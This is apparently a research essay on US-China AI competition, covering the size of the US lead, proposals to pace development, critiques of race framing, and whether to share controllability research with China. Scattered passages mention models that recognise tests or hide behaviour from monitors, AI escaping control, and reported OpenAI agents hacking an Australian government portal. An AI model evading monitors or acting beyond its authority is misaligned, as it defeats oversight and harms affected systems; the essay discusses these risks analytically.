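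| What is compared | US lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best public models, by release date | About 7 months on average | Epoch AI, in ChinaTalk, late 2026 |
| Scores on dozens of tests | About 6.5 months | 80,000 Hours, late 2026 |
| Best models, including unreleased ones | About 9 months | Author's estimate in ChinaTalk, late 2026 |
| Best models, if China could not learn from US ones | About 13–14 months | ChinaTalk, late 2026 |
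| Computing power of leading laboratories | About 16 to 1 | Institute for Progress, in ChinaTalk, late 2026 |
| Computing power of the two countries | About 9 to 1 | Parrack, 29 October 2026 |

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that a 16-to-1 advantage in computing power should be worth a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past. It also estimates that distillation reduces the lead over China by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one other researchers observe. Evidence on distillation is scarce, though, so this agreement is only weak support for the estimates.

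Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings. If all four count equally, each is worth about three and a quarter months. A US laboratory that gave up half its computing power would then eventually lose about half of its present lead of six or seven months.

Amodei's limit also assumes that Chinese companies would keep up their pace while American ones slowed. The ChinaTalk article disputes this, because Chinese companies save time by following American ones. They distil American models, copy proven techniques and buy training data after its price has fallen. If the United States had a seven-month lead and a slowdown delayed it by twelve months, it would end up five months behind if China kept up its pace. But if China, with less to copy, also lost six months, the United States would still be one month ahead.

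This argument gets weaker as American companies get better at stopping distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If China could no longer learn from American models, the lead might grow towards 13 months. But an American slowdown would no longer slow China, so each month of delay would shorten the lead by a full month.

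### How far ahead is far enough?

Qian objects that people who want to get ahead first don't say when they would be far enough ahead to slow down. On a trip to Washington, several people told Qian that tighter export controls would make them more comfortable with pacing. When Qian asked how large the lead had to be, none of them had a clear answer. If the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", they can always put off slowing down.

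China remains months behind on tests of frontier models, yet Americans keep finding other signs that it is about to win, such as its talent, electricity and data, or its success in selling and spreading AI. Qian thinks they do this largely for psychological reasons, and replies that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't make up for missing chips. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content, so laboratories in both countries begin by training on much the same text.

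In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the lead is supposed to be in and how a small advantage in models would become military domination. Someone who can't answer those questions will find it hard to say how many months of lead are enough.

Amodei can fairly reply that his rule doesn't need a threshold. It lets democracies slow down by up to the size of their present lead, whatever that is, and Anthropic has already committed to outside evaluators. Parrack is more precise. He estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The gain in speed is smaller because research is hard to divide up. On these figures, the US laboratory could match its rival's speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and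 customers. The government could therefore set a limit relative to China's research effort, such as twice what China spends, and start at once.

Parrack also argues that pacing may lose less time than it appears to, because safety failures cause delays too. Pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. But he warns that the lead is close to an illusion as long as China might steal the models, and that laboratories are not on course to protect them from a hostile state. Secrecy is another reason to want a margin, since nobody can be sure what unreleased models a rival has.

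This reply shows that a lead-first policy can include a rule for when to slow down. It doesn't show that governments will adopt one, and Trump's remarks don't include a figure at which he would accept a slower pace. Qian's account of Washington relies on a few conversations, so it is more useful as a warning than as a measure of opinion there. Advocates of a lead-first policy could answer it by stating in advance what they would measure and what number would lead them to slow down.

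The objection also matters more for slowing AI development than for funding controllability research. A government has to decide how much of its lead to give up before it slows development, but it can fund the research whatever the size of its lead, or without one. Anyone who says this funding must wait until America is further ahead needs a separate argument, such as that researchers or chips are scarce.

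### How Chinese state media received the proposal

The Global Times, a tabloid under the Communist Party's People's Daily, called Amodei's essay part of a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial, The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported on 14 September. According to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026), the editorial accused Amodei of wanting to strangle Chinese AI first and negotiate a slowdown afterwards, citing his demands on chips, distillation and the security of model weights as evidence. It also argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

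China Daily was similarly hostile. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, it compared the American companies' proposed coordination to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But it also called for the United States and China to cooperate on risks that neither could manage alone, and welcomed their planned talks on AI safety.

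State newspapers would probably have criticised any American proposal that mentioned a Chinese threat, so their hostility is weak evidence about what Beijing would accept in private. But the demands they objected to were real. Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in the syndicated article carried by NDTV that China would want Washington to remove export controls in return for cooperation. The export controls in Amodei's second step therefore make the cooperation in his third harder to achieve. He can reply that China has more reason to negotiate with a country that is ahead, but so far its newspapers have argued the opposite.

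### The employees' letter and the White House accord

Six weeks earlier, AI company employees had asked for less than Amodei did. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The next day, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wanted society to have "the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026), but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

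Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem such tools would address. Each laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. A reliable way to check on the others would help, but it would probably be hard to build. According to The New Indian Express, a data centre where an AI system is training its successor looks from outside like one where it is answering questions about recipes. The letter gives governments a reason to fund research on verification, which overlaps with controllability research but is distinct from it. They could begin that work before agreeing how large the lead must be.

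The White House chose a looser arrangement. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed what Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary accord. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

1. Controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
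2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the four layers limits the pace of development, so Trump could sign the accord without giving up any of the lead.

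The accord makes companies responsible for checking alignment, and the four layers include no public money for improving the checks. The auditors are to judge whether controls operate as intended. They may be able to confirm that a company's monitoring system is running, but how to tell whether it would catch a model hiding its behaviour is still a research problem.

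## The case against treating AI as a race

People who want to keep America's lead in AI and people who want to use that lead to make time for safety work both assume that the United States and China are racing. Critics of race framing reject this assumption or think it leads to bad policy. They argue that talk of a race can start one, that it misdescribes China, and that AI companies use it to avoid regulation. They also argue that racing to superintelligence would make a country less safe.

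### How the race entered US policy

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article, traces the idea to 2017, when China published its national AI plan. The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, and others. Americans have since invoked the race in support of many different policies:

| When | Who invoked the race | What they wanted |
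|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, to US intelligence officials | Billions of dollars in government funding for OpenAI |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, to the Senate | No restrictions on innovation in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2019 | Mark Esper, the defense secretary | Help from technology companies with military AI |
| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI | More research money, five times the Pentagon's AI spending, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
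| 2022 to early 2025 | Biden administration officials | Export controls on advanced chips |
| 2024 | Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill | No compulsory safety testing of powerful models |
| 2025 | The Trump administration | Fewer regulations and wider exports of US technology |

Biden's officials restricted chip sales to China partly because they feared that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the others permanently. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, and David Sacks said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Both administrations wanted to beat China, but that goal didn't settle whether to sell it chips.

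Some warnings about China may have brought in money. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while companies such as Palantir and Scale AI were issuing these warnings and winning defence contracts. Transformer does not list controllability research among the beneficiaries.

Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supported the CNAS paper. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it funded two of the research groups that the article says influenced Biden's officials. The article discloses these connections and still criticises the groups, which is a point in its favour.

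### Can talk of a race start one?

If American leaders describe AI as a contest for dominance and spend accordingly, Chinese leaders may decide they have to spend more too. American leaders can then cite the Chinese spending as proof that they were right. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe this as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to defend itself look threatening to another, so both arm and neither is safer.

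Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about AI race rhetoric in 2018. In his later chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this passage with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Ó hÉigeartaigh also thinks the story does harm even if China never responds by racing, because the mistrust it creates makes cooperation harder.

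*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how one country's racing could lead a rival to conclude that it has to race to avoid being dominated. The rival might also stop believing that both countries could hold back, even if they could.

There is little direct evidence that this has happened. The best example comes from Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the US government published its AI Action Plan. The plan's first line says that the United States is in a race for global dominance. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. That is a plausible account of how race language does damage, but it is one person's remark.

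Defenders of race language can reply that American rhetoric did not start the competition. China's 2017 plan called AI a focus of international competition before the American alarm that Transformer describes. Chinese leaders can also see export controls and new data centres, whatever Americans call them. The rhetoric has not prevented diplomacy either, since by 2026 the two governments were planning talks on AI. The objection is therefore stronger against a crash programme to build superintelligence than against the word "race". One grant application that mentions China is unlikely to alarm Beijing, although many together could help make a crash programme popular.

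### What China is aiming for

China's "AI+" policy sets targets for using AI throughout the economy, and Transformer points out that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's March 2026 five-year plan does mention general AI, but only says the country will "explore development paths" towards it. The state's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through many industries and did not give one country a sudden victory. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is also closer in meaning to "general-purpose AI", so it is less suggestive of a finish line.

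The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, but Transformer argues that their companies invest far less than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

But a company might spend little because it lacks money. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that Chinese laboratories have too few advanced chips and too little capital for a bet on sheer scale to make sense. If so, they might make that bet once they had more of both. The government's behaviour is better evidence, because it could have concentrated China's existing computing power in one national project and has made no concerted attempt to do so.

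The United States does not consistently act like a country in a race either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, and that neither it nor China has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that researchers still moved between the two countries and that many companies released their model weights. This evidence may be weakening, since American companies now try harder to stop Chinese ones from copying their models.

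Chinese companies could build AGI soon even if China isn't racing. If they stay about seven months behind American companies, they will have AGI about seven months after the Americans do, regardless of what is in the five-year plan. An American official can reasonably prepare for this, but would be mistaken to infer from it that China is trying to build AGI first.

### The race as an argument against regulation

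SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, though it is hard to say how much the warnings about China contributed.

Transformer gives several later examples. A group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race in 2025, and the group's chief executive argued that differing state laws would let China surge ahead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, and used the competition to argue for measures including faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they said would help China.

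Arbel and Tokson found the same argument in the campaign for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but argue that talk of a race persuades officials to skip the cost-benefit analysis that governments carry out for medicines, chemicals and cars.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice". Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that it depends on three assumptions:

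1. Going faster produces a lasting lead.
2. Regulation slows companies down a great deal.
3. A lead gained by removing safeguards makes the country safer overall.

Against the first assumption, Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Arbel and Tokson explain how this can happen even when companies keep their methods secret. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it said little about how the model worked. But the release showed that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek had a rival model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have kept some leads for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Those leads depend on factories and practical know-how, which are harder to copy than software.

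Abiri's evidence on the cost of regulation is less direct. Much of it concerns environmental rules, which have generally had small effects on competitiveness, according to one review he cites. This is a good reason to doubt that AI regulation would be ruinous. However, a testing requirement that delayed each model by three months would matter more to a country with a lead of only seven months.

On safety, Abiri argues that deregulation would make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, put biological weapons within reach of more people later, and eventually lead companies to deploy systems they can't control. An advocate of deregulation could accept all of this and still think falling behind China would be worse.

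The companies' self-interest doesn't show that they are wrong about China, and Transformer acknowledges that some of them are probably sincere. Race language has also supported regulation that companies disliked, such as the export controls on Nvidia's chips, which the company called "misguided". Abiri cites the narrow gap as a reason not to deregulate, while Sacks cites it as a reason to deregulate, since a country with a short lead can lose it quickly. Which of them is right depends largely on whether a country that fell behind for a few months could catch up.

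The lobbying matters to controllability research because mandatory testing would make companies pay for some of that research. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that race language brought in $100 million a year in public grants but also helped to defeat a law that would have made five companies spend $50 million a year each on such research. The field would be $150 million a year worse off. Advocates who use race language should consider both effects.

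### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply by accepting the assumptions behind such a programme and arguing that they make it self-defeating:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
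2. Governments understand this, and care above all about their own survival.
3. A rival that saw an American project nearing success would therefore have reason to attack it or steal its results.
4. To overtake every other military and AI system before they could respond, a superintelligence would probably have to improve very quickly. This would leave little time to learn how to control it, and if it escaped control, no army could stop it.
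5. If the project's leaders did keep control, they would have the same overwhelming power over Congress, the courts and the American public as over China.
6. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, and should race only if it expects the other to race.

The United States might avoid an attack if China did not understand the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if China expected to win. But the second premise implies that China does understand the stakes, and Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is unlikely, since Soviet spies penetrated even the original Manhattan Project. If the race were close enough for China to expect to win, the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

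Katzke and Futerman call the choice between racing and holding back a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. The expected payoff is then 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, for racing. Holding back is better if p is more than 1/9, or about 11 per cent. On these numbers, a government could deeply distrust its rival and still do better by holding back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work with imperfect inspections.

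Whether a country does better by racing depends heavily on how good it would be to win alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who agree that racing is a mistake, at one stage use payoffs that are more favourable to the winner. A country gets 3 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Racing is then never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their case therefore also requires that a country can influence what its rival does. If the rival copied the country's choice, holding back would be worth 3 and racing only 1. But if there were a 20 per cent chance that the rival would hold back when the country raced, holding back would be better only if it raised that chance above about 47 per cent.

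They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race whatever happens, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. An official who thinks the rival will very likely race could still use their payoffs to justify racing.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a government would race. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if America doesn't. It considers that outcome as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with national survival would go ahead, even though it would be risking everyone's lives. Inspections are meant to prevent this by lowering the 20 per cent estimate.

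They may be too optimistic about inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to need enormous data centres and to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, although they admit that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. The companies now closest to superintelligence also sell ordinary AI products, so inspectors might be able to count the data centres without knowing what they were being used for.

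The argument also applies only to a race for a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and they do not argue against a race to fund alignment research. Such a race would give China little reason to attack unless it thought that control was all America still needed for a usable superweapon.

*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, proposes that the two governments begin talks on superintelligence and work out how to check on each other. It suggests that Trump's style of diplomacy might suit the task.

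### What racing would do to controllability research

Racing could also make government spending on controllability research less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why with a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range developers know how to handle. Research can widen that range, and tests can show developers when a model is about to leave it. But such a warning is useful only if developers can stop, and a company or country trying to win a race will find it hard to stop. Much controllability research consists of tests for deception, hidden goals and dangerous abilities, so much of its value depends on someone being willing to act on the results.

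A race would also speed up development, giving researchers less time to study each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it.

Advocates of racing have a good reply, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out themselves. Researchers learn more about controlling advanced AI by studying advanced AI, and capable models can do some of the research. If AI assistants doubled what researchers could do in a month, researchers could do the same work in half the time. But a company in a race would want the same assistants for capability work, and Katzke and Futerman similarly expect states in a race to move resources out of control research. Faster progress could therefore help controllability research, but only if someone reserved enough people and computing power for it.

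Rendall and colleagues apply a similar test to Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that America could use part of its lead to work on safety. The United States would first have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a war, and its government would then have to care enough about safety to give up some of the lead. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares that much. The White House accord is at best a partial answer to their objection, since it doesn't limit the pace of development.

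### Safety advocates who borrow the language

Some people who fear superintelligence still argue in terms of the race because they want to persuade officials who care about winning it. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (Zvi, 2025) attacked the Trump administration for steering advanced chips towards countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, from which he expected some to reach China. He disagreed with putting the race ahead of human survival, but wrote that a government with that priority should at least "try and actually win it". He also claimed that more work on alignment and security would help America win by making AI easier to use widely.

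Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected in the comments that Zvi was "jumping down the slippery slope". He meant that people who see a situation heading towards a bad outcome can become so annoyed with anyone not going along that they start to help bring it about. He illustrated this with an old joke in which a guillotine jams twice, sparing two men, and the engineer who is next offers to explain the fault. Ngo asked whether trying to win was the opposite of what would encourage international cooperation, and why safety advocates should correct opponents who were "shooting themselves in the foot". He thought "Situational Awareness" had made the same mistake.

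Another commenter, orthonormal, defended Zvi, arguing that he was writing for people who wanted America to build superintelligence first but opposed limits on chip exports. Zvi was showing them that their own goal supported the limits, which he could do without sharing that goal.

The defence is right about the logic, but Ngo was worried about the effects. If Zvi's readers in government took his advice, American companies would have more chips and might build dangerous systems sooner. If the same readers funded alignment research to beat China, they would be supporting work that most safety advocates want. Ngo's criticism is therefore weaker against race arguments for controllability research, unless the research itself speeds up AI development or the arguments make racing more popular.

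In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue that AI companies and some safety organisations have used a supposed arms race, along with speculation about existential risk, to justify lower safety standards for military AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

They compare this with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found modern risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed that nuclear power should pose no more risk than people accept in ordinary life, a level he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also thought engineers in a democracy should estimate risks and leave the public and its representatives to decide which to accept.

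Khlaaf and West think AI developers now do both. They add that developers have borrowed terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", without the strict requirements that came with them. As a result, a military AI system could appear to have passed a safety process without meeting the standard for other military equipment, and an enemy could exploit its faults.

In January 2026, the Defense Department was willing to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed, which is the sort of decision critics of the race framing warned about. But CNAS also argued from national security, and it asked for more testing and more independent evaluators, so national security arguments don't have to lead to lower standards.

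It would also be hard to apply Starr's method to current AI. Engineers need to estimate how often a system will fail before they can show that it will cause fewer than a given number of deaths, and this is difficult when a model behaves differently once it recognises a test. The armed forces would have to keep many models out of dangerous roles or pay for research into better tests. Khlaaf and West would presumably keep them out, since they think many AI systems are already unfit for military use under established safety principles.

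### What the critics want from public money

These critics say little about public research budgets. They object to racing, and sometimes to citing the race to justify spending, but they give no general reason to oppose funding controllability research.

Rendall and colleagues come closest to asking for controllability research funding. They want the United States to prioritize improving AI safety, both alone and with other countries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include developing safety techniques among the projects that states could share, along with research on how societies can adapt to advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman want work on political philosophy and applied ethics as well as technical control, because a superintelligence that obeyed its operators could still destroy a democracy. None of them attaches a sum to these suggestions. Arbel, Tokson and Abiri put more weight on regulation,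 while Khlaaf and West want the government to hold military AI to established safety standards.

Someone could accept all these objections and still vote for the alignment programme that Rosenblatt and Berg want, on the grounds that companies underfund the work. But they would probably object to keeping the results from China. Rendall and colleagues want countries to collaborate on safety research, so that whoever first deploys a superintelligence is more likely to know how to align it.

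## The case for sharing controllability research with rivals

Keeping control methods from China makes sense if Americans lose something when China uses them. People who want to share them think Americans would usually gain, because an AI system that escapes its operators can do damage in any country it can reach.

AI agents built in one country have already caused problems in another, on a small scale. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Australia had no way to correct the agents. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it wasn't attacking. Better control of AI in one country would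 therefore reduce the damage to the other, and perhaps also the risk of mistaken retaliation.

### Why a rival's control can be good news

Advocates of sharing treat control over AI as a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country and one country's use of it leaves no less for the others. A control method only partly fits this definition. China could use one without leaving less for the United States, but whoever discovers it can keep it secret. The safety that comes from using it is harder to withhold. If a Chinese company stopped its AI agents from breaking into foreign networks, the owners of those networks would benefit without paying for the research or even hearing about it.

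On this view, there is no advantage in solving the controllability problem first. Rosenblatt presented China's supposed $8.2 billion fund for control research as a threat. If the fund had existed and Chinese developers had used its results, the research would have made Americans safer at Chinese taxpayers' expense.

Shared controllability research is a public good, so each country would prefer that others pay for it. Suppose that a method costs $100 million to develop and is worth $60 million each to the United States, China and the rest of the world. It is worth $180 million in total, but no country would fund it alone. If the United States and China split the cost, each would pay $50 million and gain $60 million. Race framing at least gives a government a reason to hurry, whereas a government that thinks of control as a public good may be tempted to wait. However, a country with a lot to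 lose should sometimes pay the full cost itself. If the method were worth $150 million to the United States, the government should fund it whatever China did, and could then give it away.

Sharing a method helps only if the rival's developers use it, and they may not if it makes their products slower or more expensive.

### What a rival could do with better control

Armies and secret police are among the operators who gain from better control of AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. CNAS expected American agencies to get more use out of AI once they could trust it. A Chinese commander who trusted a system could likewise spend less time having people check its recommendations.

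The same applies to surveillance. Anthropic pointed out that AI could replace the people who carry out repression. Some of those people refuse orders or warn the victims, which a well-controlled AI system would not do.

Let r be the amount by which sharing a method reduces the chance of a disaster caused by a rival's system, D the damage that the disaster would do at home, and M the harm from making the rival's armed forces and police more effective. Sharing is worthwhile if r × D is greater than M. If r were one percentage point and D were $2 trillion, sharing would prevent an expected $20 billion of damage, so it would be worthwhile if M were $5 billion but not if M were $30 billion.

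Nobody knows these numbers, but different estimates of them help explain why people disagree. Someone who thinks an uncontrolled system could kill everyone will accept a large military disadvantage for a small reduction in that risk, while someone who expects only ordinary accidents has more reason to worry about the Chinese army.

M may also be smaller than it first appears. An army that fears falling behind might deploy AI it can't trust. Withholding control methods would then make its systems more dangerous without keeping them out of use. Liao expects fatal mistakes with military AI to recur until a catastrophic one "forces everyone to reconsider".

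The risk of misuse depends on the method too. A training method that made models follow any instruction more faithfully would help a censor a lot, while a tool that detects whether an agent has copied itself onto outside computers would help little. This is a good reason to decide separately for each research area whether to share it.

### Which research can rivals share?

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, take this approach. They identify four risks of working with a rival:

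1. The research could advance the most capable AI systems everywhere, including their dangerous abilities.
2. It could help the rival's AI more than one's own.
3. It could reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's digital infrastructure.
4. It could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then judge how serious each risk is in four areas of research. Verification means checking claims about AI systems or the hardware that runs them. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as rules for reporting accidents. Infrastructure includes shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations test what models can do and how safely they behave.

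| Research area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Reveals other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

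Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier on verification and protocols than on the other two areas they consider, though they don't advise against cooperating on those. Protocols are the easiest because they mostly record what all parties already know. For the same reason, a party is unlikely to learn from a protocol how to control a model it couldn't control before.

Verification could strengthen the case for sharing research. If two governments agree to cap the computing power used to train any model, they need a way to confirm how much a training run used, but they don't need to see the model's design or its data. Measuring computing power doesn't make a model more capable, and the governments can agree beforehand on what inspectors will learn. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed observation flights over their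 territory, but only with certified sensors of a set resolution.

Cooperating on verification still carries risks. Inspectors might learn how a data centre is secured, and designing checks that run on AI chips could require detailed knowledge of the chips. A rival that helped to write the verification software could also insert a backdoor that let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying people who find flaws in it. They also mention proposed devices that would work without depending on the details of the chip. An advantage of cooperation is that each government has more reason to trust a checking tool it helped to build.

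The risks are greater for a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The people who write the test need to know which steps are difficult and what a correct answer looks like, and a rival that helped them could learn some of this. They also need techniques for getting the model's best performance, since a weak result might only mean that they prompted it badly. Such techniques can improve models generally. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers have since built this into their models' standing instructions. A rival that wanted a dangerous model could also use the finished test to measure how close it was to having one.

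Other evaluations are less sensitive. Testing whether a model gives false or biased answers, for example, reveals little about weapons. Early experiments also suggest that testers can keep their test data private by using secure computing environments. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could also jointly evaluate monitoring and control systems without most of the risks of testing models together. American and Chinese researchers might therefore compare how well their safeguards catch a model that is working against its operators, without sharing the models themselves.

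However, the paper covers areas where cooperation is already emerging or has prominent advocates, and leaves out much of controllability research, including alignment training and interpretability. It cites RLHF as a safety technique that also improves performance, which suggests some alignment methods would rate worse than verification on the first two risks. Someone could therefore accept every rating in the table and still want to keep alignment methods secret. The ratings are also the researchers' own judgements, and the paper leaves the benefits of cooperation for later work.

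Secrecy would require restricting much existing work. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

### The nuclear precedent

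The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied how rivals shared technology for keeping nuclear weapons safe. In one case from his 2024 article "Keep Your Enemies Safer", which Bucknall and colleagues summarise, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries could see the benefit of avoiding an accidental war, and early versions were simple enough for the Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons.

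Ding also stresses tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In a passage quoted in Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he argues that scientists must cooperate closely on technical work to build enough trust to share this knowledge. A drawing might be enough for a simple lock, but not for a more complicated safeguard.

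The comparison with AI works best for safeguards separate from the model, such as a shutdown procedure, and is weaker for alignment. Alignment training changes the model itself and can make it more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, which a lock can't do. And the American government had authority over both its weapons and their locks, while private companies own most frontier models and may regard their control methods as trade secrets.

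If alignment depends on tacit knowledge that papers don't convey, publishing the methods would help a rival's military less than critics of sharing fear, but it would also do less to make the rival's systems safe.

Permissive action links also had military value. A leader who is confident that no officer can fire a weapon without permission can more safely spread weapons widely and keep them ready for use. If the locks had this effect on the Soviet arsenal, the United States accepted the same kind of drawback that critics now raise about sharing AI controllability research.

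A later episode is closer to the cooperation that Bucknall and colleagues favour. In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests, while each still treated the other as its main enemy. This work helped them make progress on arms control agreements.

### How a public programme could share its results

A government that accepted the case for sharing would still have to decide what to fund and how to release the results. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025) lists research topics but does not commit any government to fund them. Researchers from the United States, China and other countries drew it up after a conference in Singapore that April. They divided the field into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release.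 They also looked for areas where competitors would gain from sharing, as rival aircraft manufacturers do when they exchange safety information.

Governments could use such a list without working together directly. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries pursue common goals separately, from collaboration, in which they carry out a project jointly. The US National Science Foundation could fund some of the Singapore topics while Chinese agencies funded others, and both could publish the results without Chinese researchers needing access to American laboratories. Open publication is also the easiest way to share because it requires no treaty, but a government that publishes everything gets nothing specific in return.

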